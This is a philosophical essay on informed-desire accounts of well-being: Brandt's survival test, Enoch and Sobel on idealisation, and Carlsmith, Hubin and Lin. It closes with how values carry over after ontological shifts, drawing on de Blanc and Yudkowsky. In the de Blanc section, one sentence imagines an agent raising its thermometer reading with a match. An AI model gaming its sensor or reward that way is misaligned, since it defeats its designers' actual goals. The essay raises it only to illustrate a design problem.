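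| Is it good for Walter to... | Informed self's own desire | Adviser model | Adviser model with Rosati's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| listen to his friends' troubles? | Yes | No | No |
| ask before criticising? | No | Yes | Yes |
| become more sympathetic? | No | Yes | No |

The informed Walter would love to listen to his friends' troubles. But he would not recommend it to the actual Walter, who would be bored within minutes and start telling them what they had done wrong.

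The informed Walter does not need the rule about asking, since he can already tell when a remark will hurt. Concluding from this that the rule is not good for the actual Walter would repeat the conditional fallacy. As an adviser, the informed Walter recommends the rule because it will probably bring the two friends back. The actual Walter wants company at dinner, so he would care about that recommendation too if he were rested and someone told him why his friends had stopped coming.

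The last two columns differ on the acting classes. The informed Walter already has all the sympathy he needs, so he doesn't want the classes for himself, but he thinks the actual Walter's life would be better with more sympathy. Suppose the actual Walter, on his best day and knowing the available facts, still sees no appeal in feeling other people's embarrassment and doesn't care that his informed self would want it for him. The adviser model implies that he is missing something good, while Rosati's requirement implies that he isn't, though he may still owe it to his friends to change.

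To apply the comparison to another case, we would ask what the informed self wants for herself, what she would want if she were back in the actual self's position, and whether the actual self would care about that on a good day. The last answer can depend on small facts about the person. If Walter were just as happy to eat alone, the rule about asking first would also fail Rosati's requirement, even if he lost every friend he had.

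## Why surviving the test should give a desire authority

Suppose a psychologist could tell Walter for certain that his desire to point out people's faults would not survive Brandt's test. Walter would still have the desire, and he could reasonably ask why what he would want after weeks of going over the facts should affect what he says at dinner tonight.

Hubin explains that Brandt calls an act rational "to a first approximation" if the person would choose it with the desires he already has and the best information he could get. Walter has an obvious reason to care about that, because better information will help him get what he wants. But to act fully rationally in Brandt's sense, Walter must also disregard any desire that would fail the test, and he may not see what he would gain by doing so.

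### Brandt's own reasons

Brandt spent a chapter on this problem and, as Hubin reports, gave two reasons for preferring rational desires. One is that people feel a kind of dissonance when they find that one of their desires is irrational, so they "in fact prefer rational desires" (p. 157). The other is that irrational desires tend to cause trouble for the people who have them. The woman who is afraid of dogs has to keep crossing the road, and she may turn down invitations from friends who own one.

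The dissonance might disappear once we explain what Brandt means by "irrational". A man who likes tripe may be embarrassed to hear that his desire is irrational, but may not care if we tell him instead that he would stop wanting tripe after picturing a cow's stomach forty times. Both statements describe the same result, so his embarrassment came from the ordinary sense of "irrational", not Brandt's.

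The drawbacks of an irrational desire give a better reason, but only for getting rid of the desire. They don't show whether the thing wanted is worth having. If a rich poet offered a critic £1,000 to admire his sonnets, the critic would have a reason to try, but the sonnets would be no better. Rational desires and fears can also have some of the same drawbacks as irrational ones. If most dogs really did bite, the woman's fear would lose her just as many invitations, though it would spare her some bites.

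Some irrational desires do people more good than harm. *Why being "rational" may not be so hot*, an unsigned reply to Brandt, describes a religious zealot who is very happy because he believes he is doing God's work. If the belief is irrational, cognitive psychotherapy would end it, along with the desire and the happiness that depend on it. He might then be miserable and want his belief back. Many people may be like this zealot. The essay also mentions a much rarer case, Thomas Schelling's answer to armed robbery, which Parfit discusses. A robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him.

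Brandt did not claim that his reasons would move everyone. He wrote that "if you are uninterested in happiness or avoiding dissonance, the 'argument' doesn't work" (p. 159). Hubin takes him to be showing only that most normal people have a reason to want rational desires. That is a sensible aim, but it makes the test's authority depend on desires people already have, such as the desire to be happy. Hubin thinks that a person still has a reason to satisfy an irrational desire if it conflicts with nothing else they want. The man with the tripe seems to be in this position if he is eating alone and has no other plans for the evening.

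Surviving Brandt's test doesn't clearly give a desire authority, because a desire can survive simply by being unresponsive to facts, which is hardly a reason to trust it. Sennett considers an adult whose psychosis is so severe that presenting the facts never changes their desires. All of this person's desires would pass the test. Brandt could reply that he was writing about people who function normally, but Sennett thinks the difference is one of degree, since many people have a few desires that are just as unresponsive.

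Brandt needed rational desire to have authority over more than private choices, because the second half of his book builds a moral system on it. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper discusses whether self-interested people would choose a society whose rules aimed at the greatest happiness. Brandt acknowledged that they would choose it inadvertently. Piper replies that an inadvertent choice has not been through cognitive psychotherapy, so by Brandt's standard it does not matter whether a rational person would make it.

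### Repairing a watch

In 2005 David Enoch argued that the problem extends beyond Brandt's particular reasons. His targets included subjectivists about well-being, who hold that things are good for a person because she wants them. Most subjectivists idealise, meaning they replace her actual desires with the ones she would have under better conditions. Enoch asked what could justify this replacement. Sobel sets out the argument in detail before replying to it.

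Someone who wants to know the time has a good reason to change the battery in her watch, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. But if a town's law made it noon whenever the town-hall clock struck twelve, nobody there could learn the time more accurately by repairing the clock, since whatever it showed would be correct. Enoch thinks subjectivists are in the same position as the townspeople. If a person's desires make things good for her, they cannot be wrong about what is good for her, so it is unclear what improving them would achieve.

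Subjectivists can easily explain why her actual desires should count, but if they rely on those desires, they have to endorse the doomed marriage. Relying on her idealised desires gives better results, but Enoch thinks the natural reason for idealising is that it helps us detect something that was already good, and subjectivists deny that anything is good independently of our desires.

A procedure can be worth improving even when it has no independent truth to detect. The townspeople might still want to repair their clock if it ran fast in the mornings and slow in the afternoons, because the shops would keep odd hours and the bread would burn. Similarly, even if being red is nothing more than looking red to people, we can specify people with normal eyesight in daylight, and nobody thinks that how things look under orange street lamps should count equally. But we may prefer daylight partly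 because it helps us agree about paint. Such agreement gives Walter no reason to change how he behaves, so a subjectivist has to find some other purpose for improving desires.

Enoch considered three further justifications. One is that idealised desires give the right verdicts. He replied that we could invent many theories that fit our judgments, so a theory needs something else to recommend it. Sobel doubts that anyone was fitting a theory to answers chosen in advance, because critics constantly complain that we cannot know what a fully informed person would want. His point is fair for Ruth's three lives, but weaker for cases like the marriage, where philosophers knew which verdict they wanted before they wrote the theory.

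Another justification rests on Lewis's observation that people trust a desire more once they have imagined its object fully. Enoch did not dispute this, but thought most people assume that values exist independently of anyone's desires. If so, people imagine things more fully because they hope to see those values more clearly. This hope would explain their behaviour even if no such values existed.

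A subjectivist could then say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and that we should replace it with something better. Enoch conceded that his argument does not count against this revisionary view, although he did not endorse it. Sobel observes that many of the best-known idealisers, including Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton, offered their theories in this spirit, so Enoch's argument applies to fewer of them than it seemed to.

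Brandt was openly proposing a reforming definition, so the concession removes the charge that he was not entitled to idealise. But Walter can still ask why he should adopt the reform, and Brandt would have to give the same two reasons as before.

### Wanting the thing as it is

Sobel thinks Enoch missed the best reason for idealising. In Sobel's ice-cream example, the testers don't need a view about which flavour ought to win. They only want the taster to respond to the vanilla and not to the toothpaste she used that morning. Sobel says that information similarly helps our desires respond to what an option is really like. There are already facts about what an option would be like, and these are not facts about value, so a subjectivist can try to get them right without assuming that anything is valuable independently of our desires.

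Sobel then distinguishes wanting something from *really* wanting it. A person's desire for X is truly for X, in his sense, if accurate and complete information about what X would be like would sustain or create it. He allows that a misinformed person wants X in the ordinary sense, but her desire responds to something that X isn't. This is why people who get what they asked for sometimes say they never really wanted it. Sobel argues that desires that respond to what their objects are actually like form a natural group, and that a subjectivist can favour them without first checking whether this leads to welcome conclusions.

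Sobel also denies that actual desires deserve to be the starting point. Enoch's version of that starting point would include desires the person knows are mere means, desires that rest on ignorance, and desires she disowns, so it would not even protect her from alienation.

Brandt's test suggests a different reason, which Sobel mentions and sets aside. On Hume's view, reason discovers what is true, and desires are neither true nor false. If a person forms a desire knowing all the facts, reason has influenced it as much as reason can, so it is less arbitrary than other desires. This is close to Brandt's own phrase about evidence and logic. But Hallvard Lillehammer objected that anyone who gives this reason relies on a standard of rationality to justify the idealisation. Sobel also doubts that most idealisers had this reason in mind, since Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs,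 and Lewis did not require knowledge of every truth either.

Williams offered another reason, that anyone who deliberates rationally has a general interest in being correctly informed. That is true of most people most of the time, but less clearly true of a man who has decided not to take a genetic test. Even if he had this general interest, it would not commit him to act on whatever desires the facts produced.

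Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, starting again from the observation that these philosophers usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. In *David Sobel, From Valuing To Value*, Enoch (2018) reviewed Sobel's book-length defense of subjectivism. Enoch's 2005 demand also applies to "really wanting." Informed desires may form a natural group, but so do strong desires and lifelong ones, so Sobel has to explain why accuracy about the object should settle what benefits someone.

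Suppose a man wants to be famous for its own sake. He imagines fame as a sort of warmth that comes from strangers, and he honestly says he would want it even if it led to nothing else. He then spends a month with a famous friend, sees people photographing her while she eats, and finds that the desire has gone. He didn't want fame as a means to anything else, so the desire he lost was intrinsic. In a case like this, it also seems right to trust the later attitude over the earlier one, because the earlier one depended on a wrong picture of fame.

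But Sobel's reason does not cover every change that information can cause. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Suppose an altruist reads it and stops wanting to help strangers. If the novel corrected a misunderstanding she had about helping, her case is like that of the famous friend's guest. But if she understood helping just as well before reading it, her old desire and her new indifference both respond to helping as it is, and the idea of "really wanting" gives no reason to prefer the indifference.

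Sobel's argument supports correcting a person's picture of what she wants, including what it feels like, and accepting any change in her intrinsic desires that depends on the correction. Brandt's test goes well beyond this. The man who likes tripe already knows what eating it is like. And someone can picture condensed milk accurately without knowing that his craving for it began in infancy, so Sobel's argument does not support criticising the craving by rehearsing its history.

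### Choosing the procedure

Even a subjectivist who has a reason to idealise must choose how to do it, and different ways of informing someone can leave her with different desires. Arthur Ripstein, another critic Sobel discusses, argued that nobody could choose between these methods without judging their results by an independent standard.

Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with Clippy, an imaginary robot that has an instruction in one part of its program to maximise paperclips. We could give Clippy more information and then check that the instruction was still the same. But we could also find out what Clippy valued by reading the instruction, so we would not need to consult an informed Clippy. People have no such instruction, only a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions that often conflict. The idealiser hopes that a procedure will turn this tangle into a consistent set of values,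 but there is nothing fixed to check the procedure against.

One might choose the procedure without appealing to the person's attitudes. Full information is the obvious candidate, and Carlsmith sees its appeal. Someone who knows everything will not make mistakes about means, and she need not hesitate in case she learns something new. But he points out that idealisers also want the procedure to settle conflicts between things she wants for their own sake. Hume's view counts against this. If she cannot work out from a few facts which of two intrinsic desires to give up, it is hard to see how she could do so from all of them.

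Idealisers therefore add further conditions, such as calm, empathy or a vivid imagination. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. If he vividly imagined the lives that the money could save from malaria, he would give it away. Most of us would think better of Denny for that, but he could also vividly imagine the piano, and we would need a reason to give less weight to what he would want then. Carlsmith also asks why a person should decide in a cool hour rather than a hot one. These conditions look like value judgments that the person has not made.

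We might instead use whatever procedure she favours now. This suits subjectivism, but she may be as undecided about procedures as about everything else. Telling her to choose by the best procedure would be circular, like telling a divided committee to choose its voting system by a vote under the best system. Deferring to her choice also privileges some of her desires, perhaps without justification. Carlsmith's Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail, and wishes that she didn't. Idealisers usually give the wish priority. But both are desires, and the fact that one is about the other doesn't explain why it should take priority.

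Her present choice could also be a mistake. Suppose she favours a way of balancing her principles against her intuitions, and then discovers that it would make her give up her loyalty to her friends. She might decide that the method was wrong, but it is hard to see how she could be right about that if the method gets its authority from her current preference for it. Some people would also choose methods that stopped them from learning much, and an idealiser will want to object that they wouldn't choose those methods if they were better informed.

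That objection appeals to the attitudes she would have if she were idealised, so it is circular unless we say how to idealise her. We could look for a procedure that she would endorse after going through it, but Carlsmith thinks that far too many would qualify. If the altruist reads the novel, she becomes an egoist and is glad she read it, but she is also glad if she leaves it unread and remains an altruist. Even brainwashing could qualify if it made her grateful for having been brainwashed.

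Mixing the two approaches leaves the problem of where to stop. We might say that something is good for her if ten copies of her would want it after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten able to check each step. Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. We cannot answer that ten copies are accurate enough, because the outcome is meant to *make* something good for her.

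Carlsmith still thinks idealising can be useful. Most reasonable procedures may lead to similar values, and even if they don't, they may agree on a good deal. He thinks none of his plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake whichever of them he listened to. Where they disagree, he prefers to treat them as advisers and decide for himself how far to trust each one. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to take orders from that self.

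This is Brandt's admission in a more general form. The result of the test is a fact about what a person would want, and it guides her only if she cares about such facts. Carlsmith goes further than Brandt because he thinks she may have to decide whether to care about them, rather than discover whether she does. He admits he has no complete account of how such a decision differs from an arbitrary one. The advice is easier to follow for someone whose values are unsettled. A person with firm convictions may have a lot to lose by deferring to a procedure she only half understands.

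### Doing without the informed self

Other philosophers think we should stop looking for the right procedure because a person's actual desires are enough. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) argued that the best response to the objections against informed-desire theories is to drop the information requirement. Philosophers had added it to handle desires that rest on false beliefs and desires that people lack because they are ignorant. Murphy thought neither problem justified adding it.

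Hubin's approach can deal with both by combining the person's actual intrinsic desires with corrected beliefs about how to satisfy them. In the cases below, the person makes a mistake, but nothing is wrong with what she wants for its own sake.

| Case | What she wants for its own sake | Her mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Marrying the sweetheart | A happy life with someone | She thinks he will give her one |
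| Wearing garlic against vampires | To be safe | She thinks there are vampires |
| Ignoring the pineapple | Pleasant tastes | She doesn't know it has one |
| Taking a lifelike robot puppy to the park | To make an animal happy | She thinks the robot can feel |

The garlic example is Hubin's, and the puppy example is Carlsmith's. We don't have to guess what an informed version of the woman would want in any of these cases.

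Hubin argues that the guess would be irrelevant even if we could make it. In his example, a woman wants something that a simple act would bring about, with no drawback for her. Because of some oddity in her brain, cognitive psychotherapy would make her fully aware of this without making her want to perform the act. She still has a reason to perform it, because it would get her what she wants. Hubin also points out that going over the facts might set off a chemical reaction in someone's brain that caused bizarre new desires or left the person unable to want anything. We would learn nothing from that about the desires the person started with.

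Enoch also objected to Hubin's view, asking why intrinsic desires should count when others don't. Hubin can give a better answer than an idealiser. If the woman wants to marry her sweetheart only to be happy, a miserable marriage gives her nothing she wanted. Counting it as a benefit would misrepresent what she wants now, and we can say so without appealing to what she would want under other conditions. Sobel, who defends idealising, agrees that Hubin's approach makes the appeal to actual desires much more palatable, and says it may fit our judgments as well as idealising does.

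Hubin treats disappointment only as a sign that someone wanted something else, so we should look for other evidence, preferably from before the disappointment. We could ask the woman before the wedding whether she would still want to marry her fiancé if they were going to be unhappy. If she says no, the explanation in the table is right. The man who wanted to be famous is harder to explain this way, because he honestly answered yes to the corresponding question. Hubin could say that he had misunderstood his own desire, but it seems more natural to say, as Sobel does, that he wanted fame until he found out what it was like.

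In 2019 Eden Lin defended judging such cases by the attitudes the person has in the life in which she gets the thing, without appealing to an informed self or a hidden desire. If she eats the pineapple, she will like the taste, so in that life it is good for her. The man will dislike being famous, so fame is not good for him in the life in which he gets it. Neither has to know everything or compare every possible life, because each only has to live one life and respond to it.

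This works well for Walter too. Suppose he takes the acting classes, becomes more sympathetic and is glad of it. On a view like Lin's, his sympathy is then good for him, even though he would not have cared about it beforehand. But suppose he joins a sect that teaches him to be just as glad that he has no friends. A theory based only on his attitudes in that life implies that his isolation is good for him. An idealiser might object that he wouldn't be glad if he knew what he was missing. A subjectivist who has given up idealising can't make this objection, but could still point to other things he wants in that life but lacks.

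People who have come to want little because they live under oppression raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Many subjectivists have wanted to replace such desires with the ones these people would have in better conditions, for example if they were more autonomous. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that this is a mistake, and that subjectivism without idealisation can explain why satisfying the adapted desires is not all there is to these people's well-being.

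An invented example suggests how this explanation might work. A woman grew up in a village where girls leave school at ten, and she has no wish to learn to read. But she wants to know what her son says in his letters, and hates having to take them to a neighbour. Learning to read would be good for her because of what she already wants, so we don't have to imagine her with a different childhood. The explanation fails if she has adapted so completely that reading would serve none of her desires and she would not enjoy it if she learned. An idealiser could still say that she would have wanted to read if she had grown up free to choose, but would then have to explain why the desires she would have had should count for her as she is.

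The philosopher Dorsey argues that subjectivism does require us to idealise people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose, and that both sides of the debate have overlooked how many different roles idealising can play. We might, for instance, ask what Walter would say after a good night's sleep, because tiredness can hide what he already wants. We might also ask what he would want if he could feel his friends' embarrassment, which he has never wanted to feel. He has much less reason to resist the first answer, since it concerns desires he already has.

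## Applying the test when a discovery changes what exists

Whatever Walter learns in his acting classes, he will still believe that he has friends who come to dinner. Other discoveries change what a person believes exists. One example, from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, is a believer who loses faith in God. Many of her aims came from a view of the world that she no longer holds, and some, such as pleasing a God she no longer believes in, may now make no sense.

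### Carrying a goal into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) studied this problem for artificial agents. He assumed that an agent's goal is a utility function, which gives a number to each possible state in the agent's own model of the world, with higher numbers for better states. If the agent replaces its model, its utility function may no longer apply to anything.

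In one of his examples, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a particular temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent now has no way to tell which states would count as reaching its goal, a different problem from learning that the goal is hard to reach.

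De Blanc considered defining goals by the agent's sensor readings, since the range of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. He found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a signal inside the agent is only a proxy for those effects. For example, an agent that cared only about a thermometer's reading could raise the reading by holding a match under the thermometer.

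His own method translates each new state back into the old states it most resembles and carries their utilities across. The translation may be uncertain, so the general rule is an average:

*utility of a new state = average utility of the old states it might correspond to, weighted by the probability of each*

Here is an invented example. An agent looks after a greenhouse, which its old model allows to be either cold (utility 0) or warm (utility 100). A sensor light comes on 10% of the time when the greenhouse is cold and 90% of the time when it is warm. The new model adds a third state, mild, in which the light comes on 30% of the time. The old model would predict the same 30% if there were a 75% chance that the greenhouse was cold and a 25% chance that it was warm:

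*0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%*

The agent therefore translates "mild" as 75% cold and 25% warm, and values it at 25.

| New state | How often the light comes on | Translation into the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10% | Cold | 0 |
| Mild | 30% | 75% cold, 25% warm | 25 |
| Warm | 90% | Warm | 100 |

The example uses only the sensor, but de Blanc's criterion also covers actions. The agent should be able to translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict there what an action would do, and translate the prediction back without losing much accuracy. It should also be able to do the reverse, using the new model to make the old one's predictions. De Blanc looked for the pair of translations that minimized the total error.

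De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five positions. His program found several possible translations, and the best one from ten runs matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one. The new middle position corresponded about equally to the two old middle positions. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other position got 0, which is what most people would expect. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for certain kinds of model, and large models would need too much computation.

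The calculation does not use anyone's informed desire. It gave the mild greenhouse 25 because of how often a light comes on. Suppose the gardener wanted warmth so that her seedlings would live, and they live just as well when it is mild. She would then want mild to count for 100, but the agent cannot work this out because neither of its models includes seedlings. The survival test starts with the reaction of someone who knows the new facts. In the corridor example, de Blanc used such a reaction only at the end, when he checked his answer against what seems plausible to someone who knows about the fifth position.

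### Running the test after a discovery

De Blanc suggested finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their view of the world changes. One way to do this is to adapt Brandt's test:

1. State what the desire was for, in the terms of the old view.
2. State what the discovery does to that thing. It may *remove* it, because there was never any such thing. It may *reduce* it, because the thing exists but consists of other things. Or it may *split* it, because one name covered two different things.
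3. Expose the desire to the new facts, repeatedly and vividly.
4. Record whether the desire lapses, persists or attaches to something new.

The last step depends on the first. Suppose the believer who lost her faith goes on volunteering at a hospital. Her desire has persisted if she wanted to help the sick, but it has attached to something new if she only wanted to please God. She should write down which she wanted before she starts the test, since afterwards she will be tempted to say that she only ever cared about the sick.

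Carlsmith's Alfred is a fairly easy case. Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot that mischievous aliens built, and it feels nothing. If Alfred just wants to make some animal happy, he is wrong only about the means. Suppose instead that he cares about Doggo in particular and would not accept a substitute. He then learns that Doggo exists but cannot be happy. He takes the robot to the park, watches its tail wag and reminds himself that nobody is enjoying the walk. Carlsmith expects him to stop wanting Doggo to be happy, though Alfred may still be fond of the robot in the way people are fond of old cars.

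De Blanc's method would probably give Alfred the opposite answer. It matches states by what the agent would observe in them and how actions change them, not by their labels. The wagging robot looks like a happy puppy and chases sticks like one, so the method would give it a happy puppy's utility. Alfred may have found a battery compartment that his old model did not predict, but the wagging robot would still be the closest match.

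The survival test might also go wrong if Alfred is like the women who still wanted chocolate in front of a box they knew was empty. The robot's whimpering could move him for years after he learned that it meant nothing. His desire would then pass the test, though he might call it silly.

In *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the outside world to be warm, just as we want our friends to be really happy and not just to seem happy. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles.

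This discovery explains warmth in terms of moving particles without showing that warmth is unreal. Hot water still melts ice. But when these people picture particles flying about, they feel no warmth, however fast they imagine them moving. Some conclude that heat doesn't exist and that their sense of warmth was always an illusion, and they may despair and stop wanting it. Others put a hand in hot water and decide that they still have exactly what they wanted. Yudkowsky agrees with this second group that moving particles are not a substitute for heat, because heat *is* moving particles. On this view their desire has persisted, though they would now describe what they want differently.

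### When one value becomes two

The people in Yudkowsky's example might also have used "warmth" for the heat of chili peppers. They would then learn from science that they had valued two different things. A fire is hot because its particles move fast, while a chili contains a chemical that sets off some of the same nerves.

Suppose that before the discovery they had filled an unheated warehouse with chilies to make the world warmer. They now go over the facts, including that the warehouse is freezing and that snow doesn't melt on a chili. Some of them stop caring about the chilies. Others decide that both kinds of warmth are valuable and order more chilies. Neither group has clearly made a mistake, because the old desire did not distinguish between the two kinds of heat. Yudkowsky would by default value both, but he allows that learning the difference might change how people feel about one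 of them.

*Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes a more realistic case, in which two people make large sacrifices to avoid coercing others. Both then come to think of a mind as a collection of parts that care about different things, such as work, relationships and morality. One of them keeps using guilt to get herself to do her duty. The other decides that guilt is one part of him coercing the rest, and stops using it. They started with almost the same value and learned the same thing, but they will now live quite differently.

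A proof in Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) helps us tell which concepts are likely to survive a new theory intact. It concerns two agents who make the same predictions about some observable things but explain them with different hidden quantities. One agent can be sure of recovering her quantity from the other agent's, whatever it is, only if her own quantity meets two conditions.

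Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled to the same temperature throughout. The first condition holds because anyone could work out the temperature from any one of several well-separated chunks of the gas. The second holds because, once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about the details of another. Any other model that fully explains what the chunks have in common must therefore contain the information about temperature, even if it doesn't name it. This guarantee is only approximate if the conditions hold only approximately.

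This improves on matching states by trial and error because it gives conditions under which a translation must exist. A notion of "heat" that covers both fires and chilies fails the first condition, since nobody can use the temperature of a room to work out how hot a chili will taste. People who value temperature can therefore expect to find it in later physics, but people who value the mixture have no such assurance. The proof concerns concepts, though, not what to value. Somebody who loved the mixture could still track both parts of it, and Wentworth and Lorell give no reason for her to stop valuing either part.

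### Which description to rehearse

The people who despaired about heat had followed Brandt's instructions. They vividly pictured a true and available fact, and their desire faded. The people with their hands in the water had also considered something true, but their desire did not fade.

Yudkowsky explains well why picturing particles has this effect. He argues that our emotions respond to the world as we instinctively picture it, and in that picture warmth is a basic feature of things. We learn physics later, and imagining tiny billiard balls does not arouse the same emotions. The lack of feeling is therefore a fact about human emotions and little evidence about whether heat is worth having.

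But if vivid thoughts of particles can remove a desire for warmth, they could remove almost any other desire. A woman who loves her brother could picture him as water, carbon and electric charge whenever he came in. A violinist could think of a sonata as changes in air pressure. If they did this often enough, they might come to feel less. If the woman instead went over everyday facts, such as what her brother said when she was ill, her love would survive. Both descriptions of him are true, and under Brandt's rule both are relevant because both affect the desire, so the facts alone don't determine which one to rehearse.

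Velleman points out that the same fact can move a person differently depending on how she represents it. This problem is harder to avoid when a discovery changes our view of what exists, because scientists usually announce such a discovery in unfamiliar terms that arouse no feeling.

People have long used unflattering descriptions on purpose. In *Meditations* 6.13, the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius tells himself that the meat in front of him is a dead fish or a dead pig, that a fine wine is "only a little grape juice", and that his purple robe is sheep's wool dyed with the blood of a shellfish. He thinks these impressions show what the things really are. These are all everyday descriptions, so the problem arises even without particle physics.

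The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marcus Aurelius* explains that Marcus wrote for his own moral improvement, and recommends asking what effect he wanted a remark to have on him. As a Stoic, he already believed that only virtue is good and that dinners and robes make no difference to happiness. He chose descriptions that would bring his feelings into line with this belief. That is a reasonable way to use them, but it means he did not learn that wine is worthless by describing it as grape juice. He could have described virtue the same way, by telling himself that a brave soldier is only meat moving towards other meat.

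Neither of two simple rules seems to give the right result in every case. The first is that people should always rehearse the everyday description, since they formed their desires in those terms. The desire for warmth and the woman's love for her brother would then survive, but Alfred's desire might survive too, because in everyday terms he has a puppy that wags its tail. The second is that people should always rehearse the lowest level of description. That would rightly eliminate Alfred's desire, but it would also eliminate the desire for warmth, which should survive.

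A better rule would be to rehearse how the levels connect. Yudkowsky gives the example of a sock, which is made of threads. This discovery upsets nobody because we can picture threads woven into the shape of a sock and see that they are a sock. With a little physics we can do much the same for heat. We can imagine fast particles bumping into slow ones, or shaking an ice cube apart, and see how this amounts to something hot melting something cold. Alfred can follow the robot's motors and wires and see how they make the tail wag without any happiness.

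| What the person rehearses | A warm world | Doggo's happiness |
|---|---|---|
| How things look and feel | Persists | Persists |
| Particles alone | Lapses | Lapses |
| How the particles add up to what we see and feel | Persists | Lapses |

These results are likely but haven't been measured. Only the last row fits what most people would say about both cases.

However, suppose Alfred also cares about his sister's happiness and tries the same thing with her. He follows the signals from one nerve cell to the next and sees how they make her smile, but he can't see how they add up to being happy. Nobody can yet explain happiness this way, as we can heat. Yudkowsky accepts that it is harder to get from a brain to a mind than from moving particles to heat, and that sometimes we may not know how a valued thing consists of simpler ones. He advises us not to panic. That seems right, but without such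 an explanation, vivid rehearsal cannot show Alfred the difference between his sister and the robot. He has to rely on his belief that she has feelings and the robot doesn't, and if that belief settles the matter, it is unclear what the rehearsal adds.

### Missing from physics

Alfred might look for a rule in physics and give up any value whose object does not appear in the most basic laws. Wei Dai (2012), in *Beware Selective Nihilism*, warns that people tend to apply such a rule to only some of their values. The example is physical continuity. People who value it are reluctant to enter a machine that would scan and destroy them and then build a copy elsewhere. Yudkowsky had argued that it makes no sense to care about this, because particles have no lasting identity in physics. Wei Dai replied that pain and happiness do not seem to exist in fundamental physics either. If we dropped every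 value that failed the rule, we would have to stop caring whether anyone was in pain.

A commenter, Tyrrell McAllister, suggested a more careful rule, that we should give up a value only if its object corresponds to nothing at all. Some things, such as heat, are absent from basic physics but consist of things that are present in it, and pain and happiness may well be like this. The rule fits the cases, since it lets people who value warmth keep that value but has Alfred give up his.

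Showing that an idea corresponds to nothing is not easy. Wei Dai answered that Yudkowsky had ruled out only one way of making sense of physical continuity, in terms of particles that keep their identity, and had not checked whether there was another. Yudkowsky replied that he still cared about continuity, but had attached his concern to the continuity of causes or patterns when the older idea turned out to be nonsense. Two people applying the test could agree on all the physics, yet one might record that a value lapsed and the other that it attached to something new.

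Another commenter, Carl Shulman, noted that people's reactions depend heavily on what they see. The transporter in *Star Trek* looks like instant travel, and viewers seldom worry about it. Shulman thinks they would react very differently if they saw a machine slowly burning the traveller to ashes and growing a copy of him in a vat. A defender of Brandt could say that the second version is more informative. But people who had used the machine for years might say that a film of a man arriving home for supper is more informative.

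### Three ways to end up

Yudkowsky describes three agents who might face the discovery about heat:

- The first is confused. It has warm feelings about warmth and a theory of particles that seems to have no place for them, and it wants to resolve the tension.
- The second has erased all its feelings about warmth, as if it had never had them.
- The third feels about moving particles the way people used to feel about warmth.

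The second agent does not value warmth and does not want to, while the third values it and wants to go on doing so. Both are consistent, so the confused agent cannot choose between them just by wanting to be consistent. More knowledge would not help either. Both agents could know every fact about heat, including how it feels to human beings, and know how each of them came to be as it is, yet still differ in what they want.

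This is a serious problem for a full-information account, because the fully informed version of the confused agent could be either of the other two agents. Anyone who tried to carry out Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would also have to choose between them. The two informed agents cannot settle the choice by arguing, since neither finds the other's reasons persuasive. Yudkowsky compares the second agent's reaction to how people would respond if urged to value paperclips.

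Human beings cannot edit their emotions like this, and Yudkowsky thinks that may be lucky. Someone who decides that heat is an illusion still has her old feelings, so she can be talked out of the idea or abandon it on a cold night. She remains confused but takes one of the other agents as her ideal. Her desire for warmth may therefore survive Brandt's test even though she thinks it shouldn't, or fade even though she wants to keep it.

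### Keeping the value by default

Yudkowsky recommends becoming the third agent. He says that when one thing turns out to consist of another, we should by default feel about the second as we felt about the first. He calls this "rescuing" the value, and it is a form of reinterpretation. For heat, he suggests imagining warmth whenever we imagine fast particles, so that our feelings match what we know.

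He acknowledges that this is a claim about how we *should* feel, but argues that the other side is making one too. Physicists discovered only that heat is not a basic feature of the universe. Someone who says there is really no such thing as heat seems to be reporting that discovery, but to value heat less because of it, she must also assume that only basic features can be valuable, which no experiment has shown.

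This is his best argument, and it dispels the impression that erasing the value is simply facing the facts. But it does not show that erasing the value would be a mistake. To show that, he appeals to the confused agent's own intuitions. He thinks that few people, on reflection, would want to become an agent that values nothing, and that giving up every value whose object was not basic would move them toward that. This is a persuasive reason not to adopt the general rule, but a less persuasive reason to keep any single value. A person could stop caring about warmth because she had come to find warming the world rather odd, and still care about many other things.

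Brandt could not add this default to his test without changing the test's purpose. He wanted to criticise desires with facts and logic alone, and the default is an extra rule for cases where facts and logic leave two answers open. With the rule, people who value warmth would at least get a verdict from the test, but that verdict would depend on the rule.

The default also needs limits, or people would hold on to what was left of every bad theory. Yudkowsky imagines someone who thought heat was a fluid called caloric and came to believe that this fluid made warmth good. When she learns that there is no caloric, she could look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity. He suggests that she instead start again from the feelings about warmth she had before she adopted the theory.

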